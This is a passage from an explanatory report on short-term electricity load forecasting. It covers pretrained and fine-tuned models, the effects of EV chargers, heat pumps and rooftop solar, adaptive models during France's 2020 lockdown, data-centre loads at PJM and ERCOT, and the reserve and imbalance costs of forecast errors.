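| Noise of 0.5 standard deviations | 2.43% | 2.76% | 2.32% |
| Noise of 1 standard deviation | 2.50% | 3.25% | 2.60% |
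| Noise of 5 standard deviations | 3.72% | 5.65% | 3.75% |

On one series, moderate noise in the future covariates made Chronos-2's zero-shot forecast less accurate than it was without them, while TimesNet lost little accuracy. On the other two series, Chronos-2 was still more accurate with noise of one standard deviation than without future covariates, but less accurate than TimesNet.

It is unclear which row describes an ordinary day for an operator. The noise in one hour is independent of the noise in the next, while a real weather forecast that is too warm at noon is usually still too warm at one o'clock. Independent errors are easier to smooth out, and Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that TimesNet may benefit because it works with the dominant cycles in the data. In the FETS benchmark, archived weather forecasts still reduced Chronos-2's median error on system load, but only from 4.1%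 to 3.8%. If Chronos-2 is generally more sensitive to weather forecast errors, the unrealistically good weather data in Karlsruhe may have made its results for the control area look better than they would with real forecasts.

In New England, exact covariates reduced Chronos-2's error from 3.44% to 1.92%, a much larger gain than in California. But one of the covariates was the system operator's own day-ahead demand forecast, so part of the gain came from that forecast.

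Fine-tuning made forecasts of system load much worse in the FETS benchmark, but here it improved them on all three series, lowering the error by 13% to 14% with exact covariates. Both teams fine-tuned on one series at a time, so a lack of other series can't fully explain the bad results in FETS. Both also ran 1,000 training steps at the same learning rate. However, Kaljevic and colleagues adjusted the whole network on 64 examples at a time, while Obermeier and colleagues trained low-rank corrections on eight at a time. No one has yet worked out which difference matters, so it is safer to compare a fine-tuned model with the original on later data before using it.

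### Where a general model is enough

For a single home, a pretrained general model is as good a choice as any model trained for the task, because such training has barely improved accuracy. The general model also forecasts quantiles, which are useful for running a battery. Forecasters should still compare its accuracy with that of a simple average of recent days.

Low-voltage feeders are the best case for a general model. Chronos-2's average error was only 1% higher than that of a transformer retrained from scratch each month on the feeders' own data. A network operator with thousands of feeders, many of them newly metered, could use Chronos-2 after a few weeks of readings. It takes about 11 seconds to run for 200 feeders, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the transformer, but the difference hardly matters for an hourly forecast. An operator with a long record and the staff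 to maintain a trained model would still gain a little accuracy from one, mainly beyond the first six hours of the forecast.

Training a model for a control area is worthwhile because the records go back many years, a single model is enough, and in Karlsruhe the transformer's error was 23% lower than Chronos-2's. The main alternative is to fine-tune a general model. In tests by Kaljevic and colleagues, a fine-tuned model beat TimesNet by 12% to 13% with exact covariates, but TimesNet had only a week of context, and the tests did not include the kind of transformer that beat Chronos-2 in Karlsruhe.

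The evidence is much thinner for offices, schools and factories. The Karlsruhe benchmark doesn't report its customers by class, Obermeier and colleagues acknowledge that commercial buildings are underrepresented in their benchmark, and the Japanese test covered one office building, using older models and a single day of context. A general model is still the natural choice for a new office with three weeks of readings, since a model trained on the building's own data would have little to learn from. Schools are likely to be harder, because with quarter-hourly readings the context at the start of the summer holiday goes back only 85 days and includes nothing from the previous summer. Hourly readings extend it to 341 days, which still misses the start of the previous year's holiday.

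## Electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels

A model that has forecast a household's load well for years can fail the week the household gets a car charger. Yesterday's load no longer has the same relation to today's, even though the utility still lists the customer as a home and the occupants and their other appliances haven't changed. A new heat pump or solar panels have a similar effect. Retraining can remove part of the extra error, but how much depends on the equipment.

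### A charger that runs on some evenings

A hypothetical home has an average load of 1 kW, with a standard deviation of 0.8 kW. Its load follows a fixed daily pattern plus random variation, and the best possible day-ahead forecast has an RMSE of 0.70 kW. The household then installs a 7 kW charger and charges a car for three hours on one evening in three, chosen at random. Charging starts at 17:00, 18:00, 19:00 or 20:00 with equal probability.

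Each session uses 21 kWh, or 7 kWh a day on average, so the home's average load rises from 1 to 1.29 kW. The charger runs in only one hour out of 24, but its effect on the variance is much larger. It adds

$$7^2\times\frac{1}{24}\times\frac{23}{24}=1.96\ \text{kW}^2$$

to the original 0.64 kW², which doubles the standard deviation to 1.61 kW.

Charging also makes yesterday's load a worse predictor of today's. A persistence forecast, which copies the previous day's load, predicts a 7 kW block after an evening with charging, but that block is absent two times out of three. The forecast's RMSE rises from 0.99 to 2.07 kW, and the correlation between the load and its value a day earlier falls from 0.23 to 0.18.

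Because the timing is uncertain, the forecast with the lowest squared error spreads the charging over the evening. If a car that draws 7 kW is charging at 19:00 on a quarter of evenings, the forecast adds 1.75 kW at that hour. Only better information about the driver's plans can lower the error further.

| What the forecaster knows a day ahead | Lowest possible RMSE |
|---|---|
| Whether the car will charge, and when | 0.70 kW |
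| Whether it will charge, but not when | 1.16 kW |
| When it would start, but not whether it will charge | 1.36 kW |
| Neither | 1.46 kW |

If a model's forecasts stay the same after a car charger is installed, its RMSE is 1.59 kW, and retraining could lower this only to 1.46 kW. Retraining could therefore remove 19% of the squared error that the charger adds, which is the transfer loss. The other 81% can't be removed without new inputs.

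Heat pumps and solar panels depend much more on the weather than electric cars do. A heat pump raises load as the temperature falls, and solar panels reduce the metered load when the sun shines. A model trained before they were installed has learned neither relation, so its transfer loss can be large, but retraining it with weather inputs can recover much of the lost accuracy.

### The same equipment on different loads

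Fias and colleagues measured how much electric cars and solar panels change the load of homes, factories and an office. They took a year of load data for each consumer, then added car charging and subtracted solar output. For three Flemish homes and three German factories, they simulated charging from Dutch statistics on start times, durations and energy, and they scaled a Belgian solar curve. They increased the size of the equipment from zero to 7 kW at the homes and from zero to 30 kW at the factories. The office already had electric cars and solar panels, so they used its metered charging and solar output on weekdays.

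Some of the uncertainty measures use only the resulting load, such as its standard deviation within a day, its highest value, and its ramp (the average change from one reading to the next). Others compare the load with and without the equipment. The Wasserstein distance, for example, is the average amount by which the load values must change to turn one distribution into the other. The table gives the average standard deviation within a day.

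| Consumer | Average load | No equipment | With solar | With cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized home | 0.29 kW | 0.30 kW | 1.42 kW | 1.63 kW |
| Factory with steady load | 1,925 kW | 155 kW | 154 kW | 155 kW |
| Factory with a morning dip | 8.7 kW | 2.45 kW | 6.12 kW | 5.35 kW |
| Factory busy in working hours | 67 kW | 47.2 kW | 46.9 kW | 48.7 kW |
| Office, weekdays | 168 kW | 32.2 kW | 30.2 kW | 54.3 kW |

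Annual use, standard deviation, ramp and peak all changed by less than 1% at the steady factory, but the standard deviation more than doubled at the factory with a morning dip. This is mainly because the factories differ in size. The 30 kW of equipment is 1.6% of the steady factory's average load and more than three times the other factory's average load. A megawatt of rooftop panels would change a steady factory's load considerably too.

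At the office, cars raised the standard deviation by 68% by these figures, but the paper's text gives 32%. Solar lowered it slightly because the panels produce most when the office uses most. Cars and panels partly offset each other because the cars charge during the day. With both, the standard deviation was 39.7 kW, which is 24% lower than adding their separate effects would give but 23% higher than with neither. The corresponding reduction was 21% for homes and 6% for factories busy in working hours.

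A load can score higher on these measures without being harder to forecast. Solar raises the home's standard deviation almost fivefold, but much of the added variation follows the sun's predictable daily cycle. Some of the measures don't depend on the consumer at all. The mean absolute difference between the loads with and without solar was 1.13 kW for all three homes, because it is the average output of the panels, which were the same for each home.

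### Forecasts of charging load

*Electric Vehicle Charging Load Forecasting* (Kyriakopoulos and Theodoridis, 2026) compared five methods on records from charging stations in four cities. The methods used past charging and the calendar, but not weather or prices. They forecast the load of single stations, of regions containing one or more stations, and of whole cities. The table shows which method had the lowest mean absolute error.

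| City | 10 to 30 minutes ahead | 2 to 8 hours ahead | 1 to 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto | XGBoost for stations, transformer for regions and city | Transformer | LSTM for stations and regions, transformer for city |
| Boulder | Transformer | ARIMA for stations and regions, LSTM for city | Transformer |
| Dundee | ARIMA for stations, transformer for regions and city | GRU | LSTM for stations and regions, GRU for city |
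| Perth | LSTM | GRU | GRU |

No method was the most accurate everywhere, even at a single horizon. The errors are in standardised units, so they can be used to compare methods at one level, such as stations or regions, but not to compare levels. For stations in Perth, the lowest error was 0.43 at 30 minutes, 0.41 at eight hours and 0.60 at five days. For regions there, it was 0.99, 0.89 and 1.41. Kyriakopoulos and Theodoridis explain that errors can fall at longer horizons because the forecasts cover longer periods, which smooths out individual charging sessions, so a lower error doesn't mean that a given hour is easier to predict further ahead.

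For single stations in Palo Alto, the best method had an RMSE of 1.02 standard deviations ten minutes ahead, about the same as always predicting the average. This looks surprisingly poor because most charging sessions last much longer than ten minutes, so repeating the latest reading should do far better. The comparison does not include that forecast as a separate method. Much of the error may have come from giving the models their own earlier forecasts as inputs instead of new readings.

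In Dundee, the transformer's city-wide error in day-ahead forecasts was 93.6, compared with 23.9 for the GRU. Kyriakopoulos and Theodoridis suspect overfitting, because Dundee had the most stations but relatively few charging sessions. The transformer's city-wide error was 51 times its error for a single station. If the city figure is a sum over the 67 stations, independent errors would have made it only about eight times the single-station error, so most of the stations' errors must have had the same sign.

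Home charging is harder to smooth out because a household usually has only one or two cars. Skala, Elgalhud and colleagues (2023), in *Interval Load Forecasting for Individual Households*, trained a separate LSTM for each of four homes with electric cars in London, Ontario, and forecast one hour ahead. The average error was between 63% and 122% of the actual load, depending on the method and on whether the data included the COVID-19 lockdown. The study included no homes without electric cars, so it's unclear how much of this error came from charging. In Danish and Grolinger's test of four houses, the one with an electric car did not have the highest percentage error.

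Skala and colleagues forecast a range for each hour as well as a single value. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but Skala and colleagues kept it on while the network made many forecasts from the same inputs. They centred the range on the average of these forecasts and used their standard deviation to set its width.

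For one home, an interval of one standard deviation either side of the forecast contained 28% of the actual readings. Two standard deviations contained 51%, three contained 68% and five contained 82%. If the errors were normally distributed and the width were right, one standard deviation would contain 68%, so these intervals were about a third as wide as they should have been.

Skala and colleagues blame the randomness of charging, but a correct interval would widen to allow for that. The uncertainty of a forecast has two parts:

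$$\sigma^2_{\text{forecast}}=\sigma^2_{\text{load}}+\sigma^2_{\text{model}}.$$

Dropout estimates only the uncertainty about the network's parameters, not the irreducible error, which is probably much larger in a home with a charger. A model that learns quantiles with the pinball loss is a better choice, because it fits the spread of the actual readings.

### Homes with heat pumps

*The impact of heat pumps on day-ahead energy community load forecasting* (Semmelmann, Hertel and colleagues, 2024) uses measured household and heat-pump loads from Hamelin, Germany. According to pv magazine's *Researchers propose new models for heat pump load forecasting in energy communities* (2024), the heat pumps and their backup heating rods raised the combined peak of 38 homes from 20.1 to 80.1 kW, or from about 0.5 to 2.1 kW per home. Grouping homes flattens this peak less than it flattens the peak from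 electric-car charging, because cold weather reaches every home at once.

The best forecasting method also changed. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and XGBoost forecast the ordinary household load reasonably well, but transformers improved the forecasts significantly once the community had heat pumps. Semmelmann and colleagues gave the models the actual weather for the day ahead, so errors would be larger in practice, where only a weather forecast is available.

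Cold weather also makes the load of a single home less certain. Semmelmann and Brudermueller (2025), in *Rapidly Trainable Large-Scale Probabilistic Heat Pump Load Forecasting*, sorted hourly readings from 1,193 Swiss homes with heat pumps by outdoor temperature, in steps of 1 °C. In colder weather, the typical load was higher and the range of loads was wider. A model trained only on a mild season is therefore likely to forecast too little load and too narrow a range in cold weather.

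They used the distribution at each temperature as a forecast and found it as accurate as gradient boosting, though it trained in two seconds instead of almost two hours. However, the accuracy figures may contain a scaling fault. For both methods, the pinball loss rose almost in proportion to the quantile, from 0.114 at 10% to 0.817 at 90%. Forecasting zero for every hour would produce nearly the same pattern for homes that average a little over 1 kW.

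vom Scheidt, Dong and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Household Loads*, tested electric heating and solar panels together. They took metered loads from ten homes with electric heating and ten without, all in the Chicago area, and created versions with solar by subtracting simulated output. The models forecast quantiles one hour ahead. The table shows the average pinball loss of the same LSTM with and without archived weather forecasts as inputs.

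| Homes | Without weather | With weather |
|---|---|---|
| Neither heating nor solar | 0.190 kWh | 0.202 kWh |
| Electric heating | 0.206 kWh | 0.212 kWh |
| Solar | 0.139 kWh | 0.139 kWh |
| Both | 0.151 kWh | 0.139 kWh |

Weather inputs clearly helped only the homes with both. In a forecast one hour ahead, the latest readings already reflect most of the weather's effect, and one year of data contains little more than one heating season to learn from. Weather should matter more in a day-ahead forecast.

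The lower losses with solar are harder to explain. Vom Scheidt and colleagues suggest that the models captured the panels' regular daily cycle. But panels don't make the occupants' use of appliances more regular, and they have no effect at night. Solar output may partly offset the load from air conditioning, which would remove some variation in summer. A test with metered panels would show whether the effect is real.

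### Solar output hidden behind the meter

Many utilities can't tell how much power a home's solar panels produce. The meter records only net load $n=c-g$, where $c$ is consumption and $g$ is solar output, so a reading of 1 kW could mean 1 kW of consumption at night or 4 kW of consumption minus 3 kW of solar output at noon. Separating consumption from solar output would let a forecaster predict the first from the household's habits and the second from the weather.

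In *Behind-the-Meter Photovoltaic Visibility from Net Smart Meters*, Zheng and Wang (2026) trained six kinds of neural network to estimate past solar output from net load, sunshine and temperature. They used 299 homes around Sydney whose panels had their own meters, and kept about 60 of them out of training. Over the same final six months, the best network had a mean absolute error in daylight of 0.104 kW for the homes it had trained on and 0.185 kW for the homes kept out. The choice of test accounted for 79% of the variation in error, and the choice of network for 18%.

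They then moved the networks to Austin, Texas, and fine-tuned them on a few local homes with separately metered panels. These are the results for the temporal convolutional network, which had the lowest error after fine-tuning on five homes.

| Reference homes in Austin | Error on other Austin homes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.554 kW |
| 1 | 0.392 kW |
| 3 | 0.373 kW |
| 5 | 0.353 kW |
| 10 | 0.377 kW |

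Across the six networks, five reference homes reduced the error by 28% to 36%. One home was enough for most of that reduction, and ten were little better than five. For the network in the table, five homes closed just over half of the gap between its error in Austin and its error of 0.188 kW on new homes in Sydney. The rest of the gap isn't necessarily transfer loss, because the Austin homes may have larger panels.

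The evidence from Austin is limited, since each of the five test splits used only three test homes. Even the row with no reference homes relied on some local data, because Zheng and Wang scaled the data using 14 Austin homes. Still, metering a few volunteers looks like a cheap way to improve solar estimates for a whole district, because neighbouring roofs get similar sunlight. Metering a few car chargers could show how often people in the area charge, but not when a particular household will plug in on a given night.

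### Inputs that would help, and their cost

A register of chargers would let a utility move a home to a model trained on similar homes as soon as the charger is installed. In the worked example, that could lower the RMSE from 1.59 to 1.46 kW. Registration takes little effort and reveals only that the household has a charger, but it doesn't help predict when the car will charge.

A separate meter on the charger shows how much power it draws and whether the driver has regular habits. If the driver charges at random, past sessions can't lower the error below 1.46 kW. Each home's extra meter costs money and records when the car is there. The car's battery level would help predict whether it will charge tonight, but it also shows how far the household has been driving.

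Tariffs can make the start time more predictable. If a cheap rate begins at 23:00 and the driver sets a timer, the forecaster knows when any charging would start, and the best possible RMSE falls to 1.36 kW. The utility already knows the customer's tariff, so adding it as an input takes almost no extra effort.

Software that controls the charging can provide the start time directly. In *A Forecast-Based Load Management Approach for Commercial Buildings*, Steens, Telle and colleagues (2021) simulated chargers at a commercial building with a limited grid connection. Scheduling the cars around the forecast load cut the peak overload from 65 to 20 kW, but charging took slightly longer on average. Drivers have to accept that delay, and probably have to say when they need the car.

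Skala and colleagues used only meter and weather data and avoided collecting data on charging habits or vehicles. Even so, they obtained the meter readings through a platform that requires the customer's consent, and a non-disclosure agreement protects the data.

For heat pumps, the most useful facts are whether a home has one and how large the pump is. Fürst and Chen, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, point out that network operators need to know which heating systems customers have because a switch to heat pumps can raise peak load. Collecting such details on site is slow. *HEAPO* (Brudermueller, Fleisch and colleagues, 2025) provides meter data from 1,408 Swiss homes with heat pumps, but its detailed records of the installations came from 410 visits by energy consultants.

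A utility without a register of heat pumps can try to detect them from data it already has. Lee and Drouin (2025), in *Forecasting residential heating and electricity demand with scalable, high-resolution, open-source models*, compared estimated demand with actual consumption and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.77. This is the probability that a randomly chosen home with a heat pump scores higher than a randomly chosen home without one, so guessing would give 0.5. Building attributes alone, which require no meter readings, gave 0.72. With either method, a utility would assign many homes to the wrong model.

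## What changing demand does to grid operators

Heat pumps and car chargers are added to a grid one home at a time, so its operator has years to adjust. In March 2020, by contrast, governments closed offices, schools and shops within days, and the people who used them stayed at home. The lockdowns were a natural experiment for forecasters because almost all consumers changed their behaviour at once, on a known date, and for a reason unrelated to the forecasting models.

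### France before, during and after the lockdown

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested how forecasts of the French national load would have performed during the lockdown. The three researchers work at EDF, the main French electricity supplier, and used the kind of model EDF relies on most, a generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM learns a separate smooth curve for the effect of each input, such as temperature or the time of year, and adds the effects together. This one also used the day of the week and the load one day and one week earlier, and was trained on data from 2012 to August 2019.

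From September 2019 to mid-March 2020, the GAM's average error was 1.39% of the actual load. It rose to 4.83% in the first month of the lockdown and was 3.12% from mid-April to early June, a period that includes the reopening in May. An operator's errors would have been somewhat larger, because the GAM used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

The GAM kept forecasting too much load after demand fell and the weekday load curve came to resemble a Saturday's. In normal times, load rises sharply from Sunday to Monday as workplaces open, and the model had been fitted to that pattern. Retraining it on lockdown data lowered the weight on the previous day's load for working days, most of all for Mondays, and raised it for Saturdays. The same Sunday load now called for a lower Monday forecast, so the extra error was largely transfer loss from one period to a later one.

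The forecasts that EDF and other companies used in those weeks were probably better than the GAM's, because experts corrected them by hand. But they could still have been more accurate. Obst and colleagues cite an earlier study that treated the lockdown as a run of non-working days and clearly beat the French system operator's forecasts.

### How quickly adaptive models recovered

Obst and colleagues tried several kinds of adaptive model, which update themselves as new readings arrive. The table gives the average percentage error for some of them.

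| Method | Before lockdown | First month | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM with more weight on recent days | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, told of a break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| GAM fine-tuned on French lockdown data | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| GAM adjusted with Italian lockdown data | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
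| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Kalman filter keeps the GAM's curves but multiplies each by a coefficient $\theta$, which it corrects after every forecast:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t+K_t\,(y_t-\hat y_t).$$

The gain $K_t$ sets how much of the latest error goes into the correction. It is large when the filter's estimate is uncertain and shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose the filter estimates only one coefficient, the level of the load, and treats it as constant. After 2,000 ordinary days, a month of lower load would move the estimate only 1.5% of the way to the new level. Resetting the filter's uncertainty to its starting value on the first day of the lockdown would let the estimate move 90% of the way in nine days.

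The reset explains most of the difference between the two Kalman filters in the table. The filter with the reset removed about 59% of the extra error in the first month and 88% in the following weeks, while the filter without it was hardly better than the unchanged GAM. The researchers supplied the date of the break rather than having the software detect it. An operator could have done the same, since the government had announced the date.

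Even the fastest methods needed some data first. A more flexible Kalman filter with the same kind of reset had an RMSE of 2,674 MW, only 11% below the GAM's 3,005 MW, for the half-hour starting at 20:00 over the first two days.

It is unclear from these figures whether accuracy fully recovered. The combined forecast's percentage error was still slightly higher in May than before the lockdown, but its RMSE was lower (766 MW compared with 1,005 MW). The earlier period included a winter, when electric heating makes French load larger and more variable. A comparison with the same weeks of another year would have been fairer.

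### Why a lockdown is not a new building

The French results are encouraging for an operator whose customers change their habits, but they offer little evidence of how well a model would work on a building it has never forecast. The French model had more than seven years of data from the same consumers, who still had their heaters and appliances, and load still rose in cold weather. A model trained on an office and then used on a school has no such data from the school.

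A change in load is also much easier to detect in the national total than in a single home. Suppose a forecaster gets one new reading a day and wants to estimate a shift in load with a standard error of at most half its size. If the national load shifts by 5% and the ordinary error is 1.4%, one day is enough. For a home with a 20% shift and an ordinary error of 70%, it takes 49 days, by which time the household may have changed its routine again.

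The adjustment based on Italian data is a closer test of transfer, although between countries instead of buildings. Italy's lockdown began a week before France's. Obst and colleagues measured how the coefficients of an Italian model changed, scaled the changes to the size of French demand, and added them to the French model before it had been trained on any lockdown data. Over the first two days, this reduced the RMSE at 20:00 to 1,984 MW, a third less than the unchanged GAM's.

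Negative transfer followed when Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand. From mid-April, the model adjusted with Italian data had almost twice the error of the unchanged one. Fine-tuning it on French data reduced the error to 1.72%. The Italian data were most useful before French data were available, but they made forecasts worse once the model was no longer checked against French demand.

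### Data centres and the day-ahead forecast

Much of the argument about data centres concerns forecasts for years ahead, where the main uncertainty is which projects companies will build. ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, issued a preliminary forecast that peak demand could reach 367,790 MW in 2032, more than four times the record set in 2023. Officials agreed that this was probably too high, according to Banner Press' *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand* (2026). PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in the eastern United States, plans to publish a yearly check of its long-term data-centre forecasts, according to Boyd's *Data Center Accuracy Report* (2026). Neither ERCOT's forecast nor PJM's check applies to tomorrow's forecast, which covers only the sites already connected.

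Data centres have not obviously made PJM's day-ahead forecasts less accurate so far. The average hourly error was 1.02% in October 2025 (Smith and Kimmel, 2025, *System Operations Report*) and 1.78% that December (Smith and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). In July 2026 it was 1.60%, and the error at the daily peak was 1.77% (Smoker and Kimmel, 2026, *System Operations Report*). PJM did worse in January 2026, when it overestimated demand during a winter storm and had relatively high errors (RTO Insider, *load forecast error* page).

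Smoker and Kimmel list seven days in July 2026 when the error at the peak exceeded 3%, PJM's benchmark for a bad day, and they attribute all seven errors to the weather. PJM forecast too much load on three days that were cooler than expected, two of them with smoke in the air, and too little on four days that were hotter than expected. On 28 July the error averaged −0.05% over the whole day, but the forecast for the peak was 3.4% too low.

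This is only weak evidence that data centres are harmless, because the reports don't break the error down by consumer class. They also explain only the days when the peak forecast was far off. A group of data centres that drew 1% more than expected every hour of the month could go unnoticed.

Texas has a harder problem, because many of its largest new consumers mine cryptocurrency and can switch off within minutes. EIA (2024) expected large flexible loads, mostly miners and data centres, to use about 10% of ERCOT's electricity in 2025. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) reports observed loads of 3,700 MW for crypto mining and 1,400 MW for data centres. One group of data centres had approval to draw 2,805 MW but had never drawn more than 1,397 MW, so a forecast based on the approved figure would have been at least twice the actual load.

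ERCOT therefore forecasts flexible loads separately, with machine-learning models that it retrains every day. The models forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, as well as the next 24 hours and the next week. Butler found that combining several models improved accuracy, and that a good forecast of the electricity price helped too. Miners cut their use when power is expensive, often in the evening as solar output falls.

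Large customers in Texas have another reason to switch off from June to September, because they pay part of the cost of the transmission network according to their demand at the system's peak in each of those months. They don't know in advance which interval will be the peak, so they reduce demand whenever one looks likely. Butler points out that ERCOT therefore has to predict when market participants expect a peak, which isn't always when one occurs.

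The method for this has three steps:

1. Collect the load of the current month so far, the forecast for the coming week, and last year's load, scaled up for growth.
2. Pick the 11 days with the highest load.
3. If one of them falls in the coming week, forecast that day from past days on which miners cut demand sharply, instead of from ordinary summer days.

A model trained on offices or factories would miss this behaviour, because load in those buildings usually rises on hot afternoons. In June 2025, Butler still saw room for improvement, and one of the next steps was to add the model to the control room's tools.

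The error from flexible loads is hard to isolate in ERCOT's published forecast performance. ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview July 2026* (2026) sets a goal of 4,000 MW for the mean absolute error of its day-ahead net-load forecast. That is about 5% of the average load in one record week in August, which DiGangi's *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (2026) reports as 74.5 GW. Net load is demand minus wind and solar output, so the measure combines errors in forecasting demand with errors in forecasting wind and solar.

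NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found in its *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) that data on large customers are often incomplete or lack hourly detail, and that forecasting methods may not account for sudden changes caused by business decisions. For example, a data centre's load depends on what its owner decides to run, which weather data cannot predict.

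NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) warns that leaving large loads out of short-term forecasts could leave operators with too little generation ready and, in the worst case, force them to cut customers off. It advises operators to require a seven-day forecast from each large site, since the company that controls the demand knows most about it, and to compare that forecast with the site's actual use. The guideline is voluntary, as Henry notes in *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*. Both NERC documents describe risks but give no measured day-ahead errors.

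Data centres can also disconnect from the grid suddenly. NERC issued its most serious level of alert in May 2026 after events in which more than 1,000 MW of computing load disconnected within seconds, according to *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026). A better day-ahead forecast wouldn't prevent these events, but knowing when the load will return would help, because an operator who shuts down generators after the drop may need them again minutes later.

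### Who pays for a wrong forecast

A system operator covers forecast errors with reserve, which is generation or flexible demand that it can call on at short notice. Suppose that a system expects a load of 10,000 MW, and that its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2%, or 200 MW. If the forecast is too low by $b$ on average, the probability that a reserve of $R$ is too small is

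$$P(\text{reserve too small})=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{R-b}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no bias, $b$ is zero, and the operator needs $2.33\times200=466$ MW for the reserve to be enough in 99% of hours.

| Standard deviation of errors | Average underforecast | Reserve | Chance that it is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 466 MW | 1% |
| 3% | 0 | 699 MW | 1% |
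| 3% | 0 | 466 MW | 6.0% |
| 2% | 100 MW | 466 MW | 3.4% |
| 2% | 100 MW | 566 MW | 1% |

If a new data centre draws 100 MW that the forecast leaves out, the existing reserve falls short in about 295 hours a year instead of 88. The operator could fix this by adding another 100 MW of reserve or, more cheaply, by correcting the forecast.

The usual accuracy figures would barely reveal the problem. The mean absolute error rises from 1.60% to 1.79%, and PJM's error often changes by more than that from one month to the next. The average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel, is far more sensitive. Over 30 independent days, its standard error for any given hour is about 37 MW, so a steady shortfall of 100 MW would stand out after a month.

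In practice, reserves also have to cover losses of supply, which can be larger. On 5 July 2026, PJM lost around 2,400 MW of solar output in 25 minutes, according to Smoker and Kimmel.

A retailer pays for its forecast errors through imbalance charges. It buys power in advance for its customers and then settles the difference between what it bought and what they used, often at a worse price. Suppose power costs €80 per MWh a day ahead, and the retailer pays €200 for each MWh it is short and gets back €50 for each MWh left over. Compared with a perfect forecast, buying 10 MWh too little then costs an extra €1,200, and buying 10 MWh too much costs an extra €300.

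With these prices, the cheapest plan is to buy the amount that demand will stay below with a probability of

$$\frac{200-80}{(200-80)+(80-50)}=0.8.$$

The retailer needs a forecast of the 80% quantile of demand, because a forecast of average demand would leave it short of electricity too often. If it has just taken on a new class of customers, its quantile forecasts may be wrong in the same direction every day, and the charges will add up.

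### One street cannot borrow from another

The operator of a local distribution network risks overloading a transformer if it underestimates demand. Suppose that each of 1,000 streets has a transformer rated at 150 kW and a forecast peak of 120 kW, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 20 kW. Across the region the errors mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 632 kW, or about 0.5% of the 120 MW forecast.

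The load on any one street has a 6.7% chance of exceeding its transformer's rating. About 67 of the 1,000 transformers are therefore overloaded even though the regional forecast is almost perfect. Spare capacity on the next street doesn't help, because these homes can only draw power through their own transformer. Reserve bought by the system operator doesn't help either, and could worsen the overload if it arrives through the same cable.

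A transformer heats up slowly, so it can usually survive a brief overload, but repeated overloads shorten its life. The risk is greatest where several neighbours charge their cars on the same cheap tariff. A distribution operator that judged its forecasting model by the error on regional load would have no warning of these overloads.

### How utilities use and check AI forecasts

Larger operators already use machine learning in routine forecasting. PJM (2024) described trials of boosted trees, an LSTM and a transformer for its seven-day hourly forecast, with separate results for the whole system and for Dominion, a Virginia-based utility. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities use deep learning to forecast load and weather, and that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on AI forecasting.

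One utility may need several forecasts for the same area. Dominion Energy (2026) distinguishes forecasts for scheduling maintenance outages from those for the control room, and includes explainable forecasts among its aims. Maintenance planners look for weeks of low demand in spring and autumn, so a model chosen for its accuracy at the summer peak may not suit them.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their policies on it. The commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for managing AI. Utilities must also report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

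The order described in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) opens an inquiry rather than an audit, and its first stage relies on the utilities' own declarations. The inquiry covers load forecasting because the commission defines an AI system to include any machine-based system that makes predictions. Of the risks the commission names, "functional brittleness" is the closest to distribution shift. An inventory would show that a utility uses a forecasting model, but the commission would also have to ask for errors by consumer class to learn whether the model works for that utility's consumers.

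Record-keeping may be a bigger obstacle than the models. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. For load forecasts, a utility can easily fix this by storing each forecast with its inputs and the model version. Load forecasts are also easier to check than most other uses of AI, because meters show the actual load a day later.

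### Safeguards in daily operation

**Tracking errors by class.** In the reserve example, operators who track only the total load need a month to detect a 100 MW omission. If the data centre has its own meter and its forecast is normally off by 20 MW, the same omission is obvious on the first day. ERCOT's separate forecast for flexible loads makes such a check possible. The check works best for large sites with continuous metering and would be much harder for homes without smart meters.

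**Retraining.** Frequent updates helped in France even before the lockdown, when giving more weight to recent days reduced the error from 1.39% to 1.26%. Monthly retraining also improved accuracy in Karlsruhe. The updates have to continue after a crisis, as the Italian adjustment showed. Obst and colleagues note that a model that reacts quickly to a real change can also react to a few odd days. An operator can limit this risk by running the updated model beside the old one and comparing their errors before switching.

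**Probabilistic forecasts.** An operator that knows tomorrow is unusually uncertain can buy more reserve for that day and less for others, which is the source of NESO's estimated savings. ERCOT uses probabilistic forecasts of load, wind, solar output and power-plant failures to estimate how tight supply will be, and uses that estimate to predict how far miners will cut their demand. Operators also need to check the probabilities against actual shortfalls. A reserve meant to be enough in 99% of hours should fall short in about seven hours of a 30-day month. If it falls short in 24, the forecast is biased or its range is too narrow, although a few bad days in a row can produce the same count by chance.

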